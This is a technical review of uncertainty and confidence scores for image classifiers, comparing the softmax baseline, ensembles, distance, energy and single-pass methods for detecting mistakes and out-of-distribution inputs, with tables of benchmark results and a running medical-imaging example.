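Monte Carlo dropout beat the plain MSP on all six datasets, usually by a small margin. ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers were much better than the MSP on tissue slides and much worse on wildlife photographs. Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats a simple softmax baseline across a realistic range of failures, and they count the MSP averaged over dropout runs as such a baseline. A more elaborate score can still do better on a particular dataset, as on the tissue slides, although results there varied a lot between runs.

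Deep Gamblers seems to help more as a training method than as a score. When the researchers ignored the extra output and used the MSP from the same type of network, averaged over dropout runs, the AURC fell from 89.8 to 66.3 on CIFAR-100 and from 101 to 54.8 on wildlife photographs. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* cites a similar finding by Feng and colleagues, who got better results from some specially trained selective classifiers when they replaced the confidence output with the MSP.

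With the vision transformer, the researchers also tested the Mahalanobis distance, which was then a leading OOD detection method:

| Test with the vision transformer | MSP | Monte Carlo dropout | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Familiar data** | | | |
| iWildCam | 86.1 | 113 | 188 |
| BREEDS | 1.89 | 1.54 | 4.71 |
| CAMELYON | 0.09 | 0.05 | 1.23 |
| CIFAR-100 | 14.2 | 13.7 | 21.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.48 |
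| SVHN | 4.02 | 3.70 | 5.21 |
| **Same classes, changed images** | | | |
| BREEDS, new varieties | 105 | 108 | 159 |
| CAMELYON, another hospital | 62.5 | 304 | 95.1 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted images | 9.77 | 18.2 | 16.0 |
| **New classes** | | | |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, CIFAR-10 images added | 238 | 240 | 219 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier, house numbers added | 456 | 490 | 470 |
| SVHN classifier, CIFAR-10 images added | 52.7 | 52.4 | 48.8 |
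| iWildCam, animals left out of training | 267 | 163 | 360 |

The Mahalanobis distance was worse than the MSP on all six familiar datasets but better on most of the new-class tests, including some that the table leaves out. The AURCs in these tests can be very high because every prediction on a new class is wrong, and they depend largely on how many new-class images the researchers added. It therefore makes sense to compare numbers within a row but not between rows.

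The pattern has exceptions. The MSP did best when a classifier trained on CIFAR-100 was tested on house numbers, and also on unknown animals. Monte Carlo dropout seemed a safe improvement on familiar data, but its AURC was almost five times that of the plain MSP on tissue slides from another hospital. An eye clinic planning to buy a new camera would want to test dropout on images from that camera before adopting it.

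The maximum logit behaved much like the Mahalanobis distance. It never beat the MSP on familiar data with the convolutional networks, but it often did better than the MSP when the new classes looked nothing like the old ones.

### A rounding error that can change the winner

The MSP results above use 64-bit numbers, which largely avoid the rounding problem described earlier. At the standard 32-bit precision, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 if the probabilities of the other classes add up to less than about one in 17 million.

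Suppose the top logit leads the next one by 18 for one photograph and by 25 for another. The classifier gives the other classes about a thousand times less probability for the second photograph, but at 32-bit precision both predictions have an MSP of 1, so they are tied with each other and with every other prediction that has a lead this large.

This matters most for accurate networks, which tend to produce very high confidences. Jaeger and colleagues measured the effect on the vision transformer for CIFAR-10, which was 98.8% accurate:

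| Precision | Top probabilities rounded to 1 | Failure AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 92% | 0.693 | 7.61 |
| 32-bit | 82% | 0.859 | 3.48 |
| 64-bit | 2% | 0.949 | 0.95 |

On CIFAR-10, the MSP clearly beats the Mahalanobis distance at 64-bit precision, but at 32-bit precision it would have lost, with an AURC of 3.48 against 1.48. On BREEDS, the MSP is far ahead at 64-bit precision, with an AURC of 1.89 against 4.71, but at 32-bit precision its AURC would have been 4.56, almost level with the Mahalanobis distance. A researcher who used the default 32-bit precision could easily have concluded that the distance score was as good or better on familiar data.

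Using 32-bit precision hardly affected the convolutional networks. On CIFAR-10, only 1.5% of their top probabilities rounded to 1, and the failure AUROC stayed at 0.937.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend converting the logits to 64-bit numbers or dividing them by a temperature before the softmax. Converting afterwards does not help, because it cannot recover the order of scores that were already rounded to 1. Using the sum of the other classes' probabilities as the uncertainty score also works, because computers can store very small numbers much more precisely than numbers just below 1.

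### Medical images

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compares nine scores on six medical datasets. One dataset matches the eye clinic's problem. It has 42,670 test photographs of retinas, and the task is to decide whether diabetic eye disease threatens the patient's sight. The other five contain colon tissue images, kidney cell images, abdominal CT scans, chest X-rays and breast ultrasound images.

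The nine scores included the MSP, Monte Carlo dropout, deep ensembles, ConfidNet and TrustScore, which compares the input's distance to the nearest training example of the predicted class with its distance to the nearest example of any other class. The researchers trained each model with five random seeds and built their ensembles from three of the five networks.

Their design separates ranking quality from classifier accuracy better than FD-Shifts does. They trained nearly all the models with the same architecture and amount of dropout, even when the score didn't use dropout at test time. They also used failure AUROC as a main measure instead of AURC.

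None of the other scores beat the softmax baseline consistently. Ensembles raised the classifiers' accuracy, for example from 83.8% to 85.3% on colon tissue and from 66.3% to 68.2% on kidney cells, but they were not consistently better at separating wrong predictions from correct ones. The researchers repeated the comparison with two other network architectures for the scores that didn't take too much compute to rerun, and again found that none was consistently best.

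TrustScore did well on some datasets but did clearly worse than the baseline on kidney cells and chest X-rays. On those two datasets, the classes overlapped more in the network's internal features, so the distances TrustScore uses were probably less informative.

The MSP did well here only relative to the other scores. Failure AUROCs were above 0.75 on all the datasets, which is well above chance, but the scores still missed a large share of errors on most datasets at a threshold that wrongly flagged 20% of correct predictions. Small differences between scores also mean little on the breast ultrasound dataset, which has only 780 images, about 156 of them for testing. The retinal results come from a far larger sample.

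### OOD detectors on ordinary mistakes

Zhu and colleagues tested how well OOD detection methods find mistakes on familiar inputs. They trained three types of network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with three runs each, and compared six methods with the MSP of a normally trained network. They first confirmed that the methods helped detect OOD inputs.

Four of the six methods leave the trained network alone and only replace the score. One is the maximum logit, and the others are:

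- **Energy** combines all the logits into one number, $\ln \sum_k e^{z_k}$, which is usually close to the largest logit.
- **ReAct** caps unusually large values inside the network before it computes the score.
- **ODIN** uses a high softmax temperature and slightly alters the input to make familiar and foreign images easier to separate.

The other two methods, outlier exposure and LogitNorm, change the training. LogitNorm keeps the overall size of the logits fixed while the network learns.

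These are the failure AUROCs on CIFAR-100:

| Method | ResNet110 | WideResNet | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.849 | 0.885 | 0.862 |
| Outlier exposure | 0.838 | 0.864 | 0.843 |
| LogitNorm | 0.796 | 0.822 | 0.781 |
| Maximum logit | 0.777 | 0.856 | 0.791 |
| Energy | 0.768 | 0.851 | 0.780 |
| ReAct | 0.749 | 0.854 | 0.681 |
| ODIN | 0.690 | 0.810 | 0.757 |

The MSP also came first with every network on CIFAR-10, as it had before, which means it beat the OOD methods in all 36 comparisons. Some of the differences were tiny. With ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, for instance, outlier exposure reached 0.9002 and the MSP 0.9013. The maximum logit and energy scores lost by much more, even though they were computed from the same trained network as the MSP, so the mistakes to be detected were the same. Zhu and colleagues report the same pattern for two networks trained on ImageNet.

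Methods that improve calibration often failed too. Label smoothing trains a network to aim for slightly less than 100% confidence in the correct class. It cut the failure AUROC of ResNet110 on CIFAR-10 from 0.901 to 0.814. Focal loss reduced the average calibration error on CIFAR-100 from 15.0 to 5.7 percentage points but barely changed the failure AUROC, which went from 0.849 to 0.846.

The most useful positive result comes from changing how the network is trained. Zhu and colleagues kept the MSP as the score but trained the network to reach a "flat minimum", where small changes to its weights barely affect its performance. They trained against the worst small change to the weights at each step and averaged the weights from different points in training. With ResNet110, the failure AUROC rose from 0.901 to 0.941 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.849 to 0.874 on CIFAR-100. Accuracy didn't fall, and on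 CIFAR-100 it rose by more than two percentage points.

They also noticed that failure AUROC could fall late in training while accuracy was still rising. A clinic that chooses the final version of its network by accuracy alone may therefore pick one whose uncertainty scores are worse at separating mistakes from correct predictions.

### Accurate classifiers with broken rankings

The MSP can fail badly on some networks. In 2023, Galil and colleagues compared 523 classifiers trained on ImageNet and found that some of the most accurate were very poor at detecting their own mistakes. The vision transformer ViT-L/16-384 was among the best at this, and EfficientNet-V2-XL was among the worst.

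*How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* plots an example of this for a system with a target error rate of 2%. The vision transformer could meet the target while keeping 61.9% of its predictions. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not meet it at any coverage, because its error rate never fell below 5%. At low coverage, its error rate went back up as the system rejected more predictions.

The paper looks for a repair that uses only the logits and needs no retraining. It tests many candidates on 84 ImageNet classifiers. One of the best subtracts the mean logit $\bar z$ from every logit, divides by the overall size of the result and takes the largest value as the confidence score:

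$$s(x) = \frac{\max_k z_k - \bar z}{\left(\sum_k |z_k - \bar z|^p\right)^{1/p}}$$

The number $p$ controls how strongly the largest logits count towards the overall size. The researchers try several values on labelled data held out from training and keep the one with the best AURC.

A small example with $p = 2$ shows how the repair can change a ranking:

| Logits | MSP | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|
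| 4, −2, −2 | 0.995 | 0.82 |
| 8, 2, −10 | 0.998 | 0.62 |

The MSP is higher for the second prediction, but the normalised score is higher for the first because one class stands out more relative to the overall size of the logits. Doubling all the logits raises the MSP but doesn't change the normalised score.

This repair reduced normalised AURC by up to 62%, using at most one labelled image per class for tuning. EfficientNet-V2-XL could then reach the 2% target at 55.3% coverage. After the repair, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective classification performance, so the apparent conflict between accuracy and detecting mistakes largely disappeared. The gains also held on shifted data.

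The eye clinic should be careful about copying this method, though, because the shape of ImageNet's 1,000 logits carries much more information than the shape of three logits. With only two classes, the normalised score is useless, because the logits are always $a$ and $-a$ after subtracting the mean, and dividing by their size gives the same score for every input.

Temperature scaling, the usual remedy, helps much less. When Galil and colleagues tuned the temperature for calibration, selective classification improved for some networks and got worse for others. In six tests by Zhu and colleagues, even the best possible temperature raised the failure AUROC by at most 0.0024.

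### What keeps real curves below the perfect one

A low curve doesn't always mean that the score is bad. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* examines the gap between a real curve and the perfect one, and names five causes:

- **Noisy labels:** the correct class isn't fully predictable from the input.
- **A limited classifier:** the network can't learn the best possible way to tell the classes apart.
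- **Poor ranking:** the score puts riskier predictions below safer ones.
- **Limited data:** the test set is too small to measure accuracy or set the threshold precisely.
- **Practical problems:** training stopped short of the best solution, or the test data have shifted.

These causes overlap, so one can't simply add the five effects together. A poor ranking, for instance, does harm by letting ambiguous or badly learned inputs into the kept set. The list is still useful because the remedies differ. If doctors disagree about many of the clinic's faint lesions, a second opinion on the labels will help more than a better score.

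The researchers tested several causes separately. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images with known disagreement between human labellers, the accuracy curve was lower for the most disputed images. Larger networks came closer to their perfect curves on CIFAR-100 and a set of car photographs. The gap widened when the researchers corrupted CIFAR-10 images or tested tissue slides from another hospital.

They then compared four ways of getting a confidence score on CIFAR-100, using three sizes of network and five random seeds. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged. Self-adaptive training, which adjusts doubtful labels as the network learns, reduced the gap slightly. Deep ensembles of five networks reduced it the most.

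The researchers attribute the ensembles' success to better ranking. But they measured this with excess AURC, which also tends to fall when a classifier becomes more accurate. Bernhardt and colleagues used a measure that doesn't reward accuracy and found no consistent improvement from ensembles. The two results are compatible if much of the benefit comes from making fewer mistakes. *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* cites several other studies that reached this view.

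The paper also describes a test that a clinic could run on its own system by training a second model to predict, from the network's internal features, which of the classifier's predictions are wrong. If this model identifies errors in new data better than the current score does, the ranking can be improved. If it doesn't, the remaining errors may come from ambiguous images, although a more powerful second model might find a pattern.

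### The probly benchmark

Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) report a larger comparison in *probly*, a paper about a software library of the same name. They compared 23 uncertainty methods with an ordinary single network, using three runs each on ImageNet and CIFAR-10. For every method they computed both the area under the accuracy-rejection curve and the OOD AUROC.

The two columns don't always test the same score. For rejection, the researchers used total uncertainty, which includes noise in the labels and the model's lack of knowledge. For OOD detection, they used only epistemic uncertainty, the part due to lack of knowledge, where a method could measure it. A method that does well in one column and badly in the other may therefore have one good score and one bad one.

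These are some of the results on ImageNet:

| Method | AUARC | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |
| Deep deterministic uncertainty | 0.928 | 0.681 | 0.798 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.921 | 0.773 | 0.780 |
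| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.907 | 0.735 | 0.743 |
| Posterior network | 0.879 | 0.547 | 0.564 |

The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a range of possible probabilities for each class. Bayesian neural networks and the Laplace approximation treat the network's weights as uncertain. Deep deterministic uncertainty adds a model of feature density to a single network. The last two methods in the table are evidential, meaning one network directly predicts how uncertain its own probabilities are.

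The single network did well again. Only six of the 23 methods had a higher AUARC on ImageNet, two tied with it and 15 were worse. Deep ensembles came first, and the ensemble-based credal methods were close behind. The evidential methods did worse than the single network on both tasks and both datasets.

The Laplace approximation detected OOD inputs better than the single network but had a lower AUARC. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble whose members share most of their layers showed the opposite pattern. Its AUARC was 0.994, slightly above the single network's 0.993, but its OOD AUROC was about 0.50, no better than guessing.

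The ensemble's lead of 0.008 on ImageNet means that its accuracy is 0.8 percentage points higher on average over all rejection rates. A slightly more accurate classifier could produce the same gain without a better uncertainty score. Training the ensemble-based models took about 25 hours, compared with three for a single network.

Small differences in this benchmark can also depend on the formula for the uncertainty score. For the ensemble with shared layers, replacing entropy with one minus the MSP of the averaged prediction cut the AURC on ImageNet from 0.098 to 0.075, a much larger difference than the gap between the single network and the deep ensemble. For the Bayesian neural network, the same change worsened the AURC from 0.070 to 0.080. Hofman and colleagues describe the formulas as nearly interchangeable for rejection, which is reasonable for most methods on CIFAR-10 but overstates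 their similarity for these two on ImageNet.

They recommend deep ensembles to people who need one method for several tasks, and deep deterministic uncertainty as an alternative that needs less compute. The second recommendation works for CIFAR-10, where deep deterministic uncertainty beat the single network on everything. But on ImageNet it was far worse at detecting near-OOD images, with an AUROC of 0.681 against 0.777.

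### Results by family

For a clinic with a trained classifier, the evidence favours starting with the MSP, computed at 64-bit precision, and checking its accuracy-rejection curve on labelled patients. An ensemble is the best-supported upgrade if the clinic can train and run several networks. The table compares each family with the MSP of a single network, except in the first row.

| Family | Mistakes on familiar data | OOD detection | Strength of the evidence |
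|---|---|---|---|
| MSP and entropy | Usually good, but very poor on some accurate networks | Moderate, and often beaten on new classes | Strong: several independent comparisons on photographs and medical images |
| Normalised logits | Much better on networks with broken rankings | Not covered by these comparisons | Fairly strong for ImageNet (84 classifiers), unknown for tasks with few classes |
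| Monte Carlo dropout | Slightly better in FD-Shifts, slightly worse in the probly benchmark, no consistent gain on medical images | Mixed | Strong that any gain is usually small |
| Deep ensembles and credal methods built on them | Best or near-best areas, but no consistent gain in failure AUROC on medical images | Better | Strong for the whole system, weak for the ranking alone |
| ConfidNet and Deep Gamblers | Better on some datasets, much worse on others | Mixed | Moderate: mainly FD-Shifts, plus the medical comparison for ConfidNet |
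| Maximum logit and energy | Worse in nearly every test | Often better, especially on far-OOD images | Strong for photographs: Jaeger and colleagues and Zhu and colleagues agree |
| Mahalanobis distance | Worse on all six FD-Shifts datasets | Better on most new-class tests, with clear exceptions | Moderate: one study with one type of transformer |
| Evidential networks | Worse | Worse | Moderate: two methods on two datasets in one benchmark |

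## Why distance, density and logit-size scores can misrank familiar inputs

A classifier is most likely to be wrong when two classes fit an input about equally well. Distance, density and logit-size scores instead measure how well the input fits the training data. They can therefore rank an ambiguous photograph that fits the training data well as more certain than an easy one that fits it badly. This explains much of why these scores perform poorly on familiar data.

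### Distance and density

Suppose the eye clinic's network reduces each photograph to a single feature $x$, and there are two equally common classes. The feature follows a bell curve around −1 for healthy eyes and around +1 for diseased eyes, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier predicts disease when $x$ is above 0, and it is right 84.1% of the time. Its chance of being wrong on a given photograph is

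$$r(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{2|x|}}$$

The simplest distance score is the distance from $x$ to the nearest class mean. A density score is high where $p(x)$, the density of familiar photographs, is low.

| Feature $x$ | Distance to the nearest mean | Density $p(x)$ | Chance that the prediction is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.242 | 50% |
| 3 | 2 | 0.027 | 0.25% |

Both scores assign more uncertainty to the photograph at 3 than to the one at 0, although the classifier is almost certain to be right at 3 and can only guess at 0.

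If the clinic refers every patient whose photograph lies more than 1 from the nearest mean, it refers the 16% with features below −2 or above 2. The classifier was right about 99.2% of them, so accuracy falls from 84.1% on all patients to 81.3% on the rest. Referring the same number of patients, but those with the highest conditional risk, would raise it to 89.1%.

Density does even worse than distance here. The two bell curves overlap so much that their combined density peaks at 0 and falls steadily on both sides, so a density score ranks the photographs in exactly the reverse order of their risk. The failure AUROC is about 0.80 for the conditional risk, 0.50 for distance and 0.20 for density.

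Nearest-neighbour scores use the distance to the $k$-th closest training example. With $n$ examples and one feature, this distance is roughly $k/(2np(x))$, where $p(x)$ is the density of the training data at $x$. With 1,000 training photographs, the tenth neighbour is about 0.02 away from the point 0 and 0.18 away from the point 3, so this score misranks the two points in the same way.

A real network has hundreds of features. The Mahalanobis distance compares the feature vector $h$ with each class mean $\mu_c$, using a covariance matrix $\Sigma$ that all classes share:

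$$M_c = (h-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu_c)$$

The uncertainty score is the smallest $M_c$. If the classes are equally common and really do form bell-shaped clouds with this covariance, the probability of class $c$ is

$$p(c \mid h) = \frac{e^{-M_c/2}}{\sum_j e^{-M_j/2}}$$

Adding 10 to every $M_c$ raises the score by 10 but leaves these probabilities unchanged. The chance of an error depends on the differences between the squared distances, but the score uses only the smallest squared distance. In the example with one feature, the squared distances are 1 and 1 at the point 0, and 4 and 16 at the point 3. The two points are therefore ranked by their smallest values, 1 and 4, and the gaps of 0 and 12 have no effect.

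### The size of the logits

The same thing can happen with logits. Adding a constant $a$ to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged:

$$\frac{e^{z_k+a}}{\sum_j e^{z_j+a}} = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding a positive constant $a$ to every logit raises both the maximum logit and the energy score, $\ln\sum_k e^{z_k}$, by $a$, but leaves the network's probabilities unchanged. Higher values of these scores are read as greater confidence, so the network appears surer of its prediction.

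| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy-based confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9.5, 0 | 0.62 | 10 | 10.47 |
| 5, 0, 0 | 0.99 | 5 | 5.01 |

In the first row, two classes are nearly tied, and in the second, one class is far ahead. The MSP is accordingly higher in the second row, but the other two scores rate the ambiguous prediction as much more certain.

Energy has a further problem, which shows when we write it as

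$$\ln\sum_k e^{z_k} = \max_k z_k - \ln(\text{MSP})$$

Among predictions with the same maximum logit, energy assigns higher confidence to those with a *lower* MSP. The effect is usually small, but it fits the results of Zhu and colleagues. In all six of their comparisons on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, energy had a lower failure AUROC than the maximum logit, by 0.001 to 0.011.

The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which depends only on differences between logits. The loss therefore doesn't directly penalize changes in the overall level of the logits from one photograph to the next.

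Distance and logit size are closely related. If a network's logits equal $-M_c/2$, its maximum logit ranks inputs exactly as the Mahalanobis distance does, and its energy ranks them exactly as the density does.

### Why the same scores catch foreign inputs

In the example with one feature, a foreign photograph could lie at $x = 10$. The formula for familiar photographs gives a chance of error of about two in a billion, so a score based on class probabilities would rate the prediction as almost certainly correct. But the photograph's distance of 9 from the nearest mean shows that it is far from almost all familiar photographs. Zhu and colleagues illustrate a similar case with two classes, where the MSP can detect foreign inputs that fall between the classes but not those on the outer sides.

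Feature size helps for a similar reason. The features in a network's last layers respond to patterns that distinguish the training classes. A foreign image often contains few of these patterns, so its features are smaller. Each logit is a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, so halving every feature halves the logits, apart from the constant. Ignoring the constant, logits of 10, 0 and 0 become 5, 0 and 0. The maximum logit falls by half, while the MSP falls only from 0.9999 to 0.987.

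Lower confidence is appropriate for an image from an unknown class. But a clear photograph of a healthy retina can also produce logits of 5, 0 and 0, for instance if it is a little dim, and the classifier will usually label it correctly. The maximum logit gives both images the same score.

Shin and Kim (2026) explain in *A Canary in the Neural Mine* that, for any given input, the MSP changes fastest along one direction in feature space, and small steps at right angles to it have almost no effect. A vision transformer with 768 features has 767 of these perpendicular directions. Distance scores do respond to changes in those directions, but most such changes have little to do with whether the prediction is correct.

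### Training for OOD detection

Some methods keep the MSP as the score and change the training instead. Outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss:

$$L = -\ln p_y(x) + \lambda\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\ln p_k(x')\right)$$

Here $x$ is a familiar image of class $y$, $x'$ is a foreign image and $K$ is the number of classes. The second term is smallest when the network gives every class the same probability on the foreign image.

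Training on foreign images can lower a network's confidence on familiar images that share features with them. The clinic's classifier labelled 95% of hazy photographs correctly, but only 60% of faint lesions. If most of the foreign training images are hazy, the network may learn to assign low confidence to hazy images in general. The clinic would then refer hazy photographs before faint lesions, even though the classifier makes mistakes more often on faint lesions.

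In an ordinary network, clearer images tend to get larger logits and therefore higher confidence. LogitNorm fixes the size of the logits during training, which removes much of this difference, so the confidences of easy and difficult images can end up closer together. (The logit normalisation that repaired some ImageNet classifiers is a different procedure and leaves the training alone.)

Strong data augmentation can have a similar effect. Mixup, which people use mainly to improve accuracy and calibration, blends two images and trains the network to split its confidence between their classes. A blend of 70% cat and 30% dog has a target of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog". Zhu and colleagues argue that methods like this lower confidence on all images and erase information about which ones are difficult.

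These results are all for a WideResNet on CIFAR-10, with the MSP as the score. The last column gives the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions.

| Training | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.9% | 0.931 | 30% |
| Outlier exposure | 95.5% | 0.931 | 39% |
| LogitNorm | 95.5% | 0.911 | 46% |
| Mixup | 96.7% | 0.908 | 30% |

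With outlier exposure, a clinic that wants to keep 95% of the correct predictions would miss considerably more of the errors. The share of errors missed rose in all six combinations of network and dataset, though this harm doesn't show up in failure AUROC.

Mixup distorted the ranking in another way. With a ResNet110 on CIFAR-10, the share of errors that were accepted fell slightly, from 43% to 41%, but the AURC rose from 0.0095 to 0.0163. The AURC gives more weight to confident errors, so mixup probably moved some errors higher in the confidence ranking. On CIFAR-100, mixup changed the failure AUROC by less than 0.01.

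Researchers also regularise the features themselves, for example with CenterLoss, which pulls each image's features towards the centre of its class. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that CenterLoss improved accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowered the average OOD AUROC from 0.948 to 0.937. Tighter clusters could also hide ambiguous images by pulling them towards one class, but Ray measured OOD detection and didn't test this.

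### What DDU and SNGP do about mistakes

Several methods try to estimate epistemic uncertainty with a single run of one network, which takes much less compute than running an ensemble. They have to avoid feature collapse, where the network gives unfamiliar images the same features as familiar ones. A common remedy is spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input. In networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, this helps keep different images apart in feature space.

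Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, use two scores in their method, DDU:

1. Train a classifier with residual connections and spectral normalisation.
2. Fit one multidimensional bell curve per class to the features of the training images.
3. For a new image, compute the density of its features under all the curves together. If the density is low, treat the image as novel and don't trust the prediction.
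4. If the density is high, use the entropy of the softmax probabilities to decide whether the image is ambiguous.

Density can detect unfamiliar inputs, but it can't also identify ambiguous ones, so the two jobs need separate scores. Dirty-MNIST was created to show this. It is a set of handwritten digits that includes many ambiguous ones, such as shapes that could be read as either of two digits. Density separated the digits from pictures of clothing but mixed up clear digits with ambiguous ones. Entropy separated clear digits from ambiguous ones, but its values for clothing ranged from low to high.

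They also argue on theoretical grounds that a model with one bell curve per class generally cannot be both the best classifier and the best density model, because the best classifier maximises the probability of the labels given the features, $p(y \mid h)$, while the best density model maximises the probability of the features, $p(h)$. In an artificial dataset with 4% wrong labels, a model fitted to the features and labels jointly was certain about a point whose label was uncertain.

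The density score works well as an OOD detector. With a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10, it reached an AUROC of 0.979 on images of house numbers and 0.913 on CIFAR-100, compared with 0.944 and 0.894 for the entropy of an ordinary network.

SNGP, from *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), combines the two kinds of information in one score. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a model whose variance $\sigma^2(x)$ grows with the distance from the training data in feature space. As *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) explains, SNGP by default uses this variance to rescale the logits before the softmax. In its usual form, the rescaling is

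$$z_k' = \frac{z_k}{\sqrt{1+\lambda\sigma^2(x)}}$$

where $\lambda$ is a fixed constant. Suppose the ambiguous photograph with logits of 10, 9.5 and 0 lies close to the training data, so that the denominator is about 1. Its MSP stays at 0.62. If the clear photograph with logits of 5, 0 and 0 is more unusual and has a denominator of 2, its MSP drops from 0.99 to 0.86, which is still safely above 0.62. A foreign photograph with the same logits and a denominator of 10 drops to 0.45. Distance can thus lower the confidence in a prediction without erasing the difference between a clear photograph and an ambiguous one.

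A later version of the work, *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (2022), reports that its method has better calibration and OOD detection than an ordinary network, with no loss of accuracy.

DUQ, another single-pass method, measures an input's distance to learned class centres and rejects inputs that are far from all of them. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that an ambiguous image between two centres will seem far from both. DUQ can therefore flag the image, but its score doesn't distinguish ambiguous images from out-of-distribution ones.

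### Testing these methods on mistakes

Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) noticed in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* that most papers on single-pass methods tested them only on OOD detection. They instead measured how well the scores separate correct from wrong predictions. They trained some networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and others to label every pixel of a street scene. They tested the networks on a mix of ordinary images and increasingly altered ones. In the scenes from CARLA, a driving simulator, they varied the weather and time of day.

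| Failure AUROC | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Cityscapes (street photographs) | CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.815 | 0.854 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.833 | 0.853 |
| DDU density | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.731 | 0.467 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.866 | 0.818 | 0.846 | 0.843 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.835 | 0.863 |

The density score did far worse than entropy on all four datasets, and on CARLA it was worse than chance. Postels and colleagues conclude that SNGP was the only single-pass method that consistently beat softmax entropy. In their results, SNGP beat it on three of the datasets but was marginally behind on CARLA.

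They attribute SNGP's advantage to its use of the class probabilities. They argue that features contain information about whether a prediction is correct, but also much that is unrelated to correctness, and that a density depends on all of it.

The experiment provides limited evidence about familiar data for two reasons. The test sets mix ordinary and altered images, so a score's result also depends on how it ranks one kind against the other. The row for DDU reports only its density score, whereas Mukhoti and colleagues would use softmax entropy to find ambiguous familiar images.

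DDU did much better in the probly benchmark because Hofman and colleagues used its softmax entropy for rejection. Its area under the accuracy-rejection curve was slightly above that of a single network. A result for "DDU" is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper says which of the two scores it used.

### Uncertainty about the detector's verdict

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, report that abstaining on the inputs with the highest scores can be worse than abstaining at random. Abstention in their paper concerns the OOD detector's verdict, not the classifier's mistakes, so the result is not strong evidence against distance scores.

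A distance-based detector needs a reference set of familiar images to estimate its class means. Another sample of images would give slightly different means, and some inputs would change from "familiar" to "foreign" or back. Lee and Kang resample the reference set 200 times and call the standard deviation of an input's score its verdict instability. For a simple distance score, the main part of it is approximately

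$$T(x) \approx \frac{\sigma_c(u)}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

where $n_c$ is the number of reference images in the nearest class and $\sigma_c(u)$ is the spread of that class in the direction $u$ from its mean to the input. With 400 reference images, a spread of 2 gives an instability of 0.1, and a spread of 0.5 gives 0.025.

Very unfamiliar inputs tend to lie in directions where the familiar classes have little spread. They are far away, but the verdicts on them are stable. Rejecting the most distant inputs first therefore leaves inputs whose verdicts are less reproducible on average. On CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, MSP, energy and Mahalanobis distance were all 2 to 4% worse than random rejection by this measure. On a skin lesion dataset with very unequal class sizes, Mahalanobis distance was 13% worse, but MSP and energy were better than random.

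None of this requires knowing whether the classifier was right. Lee and Kang tested that separately, using a simple linear classifier on top of a pretrained vision transformer. This table shows how much each score reduced the AURC for classification errors, compared with random rejection:

| Score | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 67% lower | 38% lower |
| Energy | 54% lower | 33% lower |
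| Mahalanobis distance | 23% lower | 26% lower |

All three scores helped find the classifier's mistakes, and they ranked in the same order as in most other comparisons. Two scores that measure the local spread of the training data did well on verdict instability but were worse than random at finding those mistakes.

### When these scores rank mistakes well

The distance score works much better when the classes are far apart compared with their spread. If the two bell curves in the clinic's example had means of −3 and +3, most errors would fall between the means and far from both, and the score's failure AUROC would be about 0.99 instead of 0.50.

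An accurate network often separates its classes fairly well, which may be why distance scores usually beat chance on real data. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 to 92.9% accuracy and measured the distance from each image to the centre of its predicted class. The failure AUROC was 0.822, which is useful but well below the MSP's 0.923. The difference also affected the choice of threshold, because with 250 labelled images Gogulapati could not find one for the distance score that guaranteed an error rate below 5%. The study used one network, one training run and a simpler distance than Mahalanobis.

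Measuring distance to the predicted class instead of to the training data as a whole also helps. Of the several parts of a distance score that Shin and Kim varied for a vision transformer, this change made the largest difference, raising the failure AUROC by 5.6 percentage points. But most of this improvement duplicated what the MSP already provided, so it shrank to about 0.2 points when they combined the two scores.

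Comparing distances to different classes addresses the problem more directly. In the original example, the point 0 is equally far from both means, while the point 3 is 2 away from one and 4 away from the other. The difference between the distances is 0 at the point 0 and 2 at the point 3, which correctly ranks the point 0 as more uncertain. TrustScore works similarly, although overlapping classes probably hurt its performance in the comparison on medical images.

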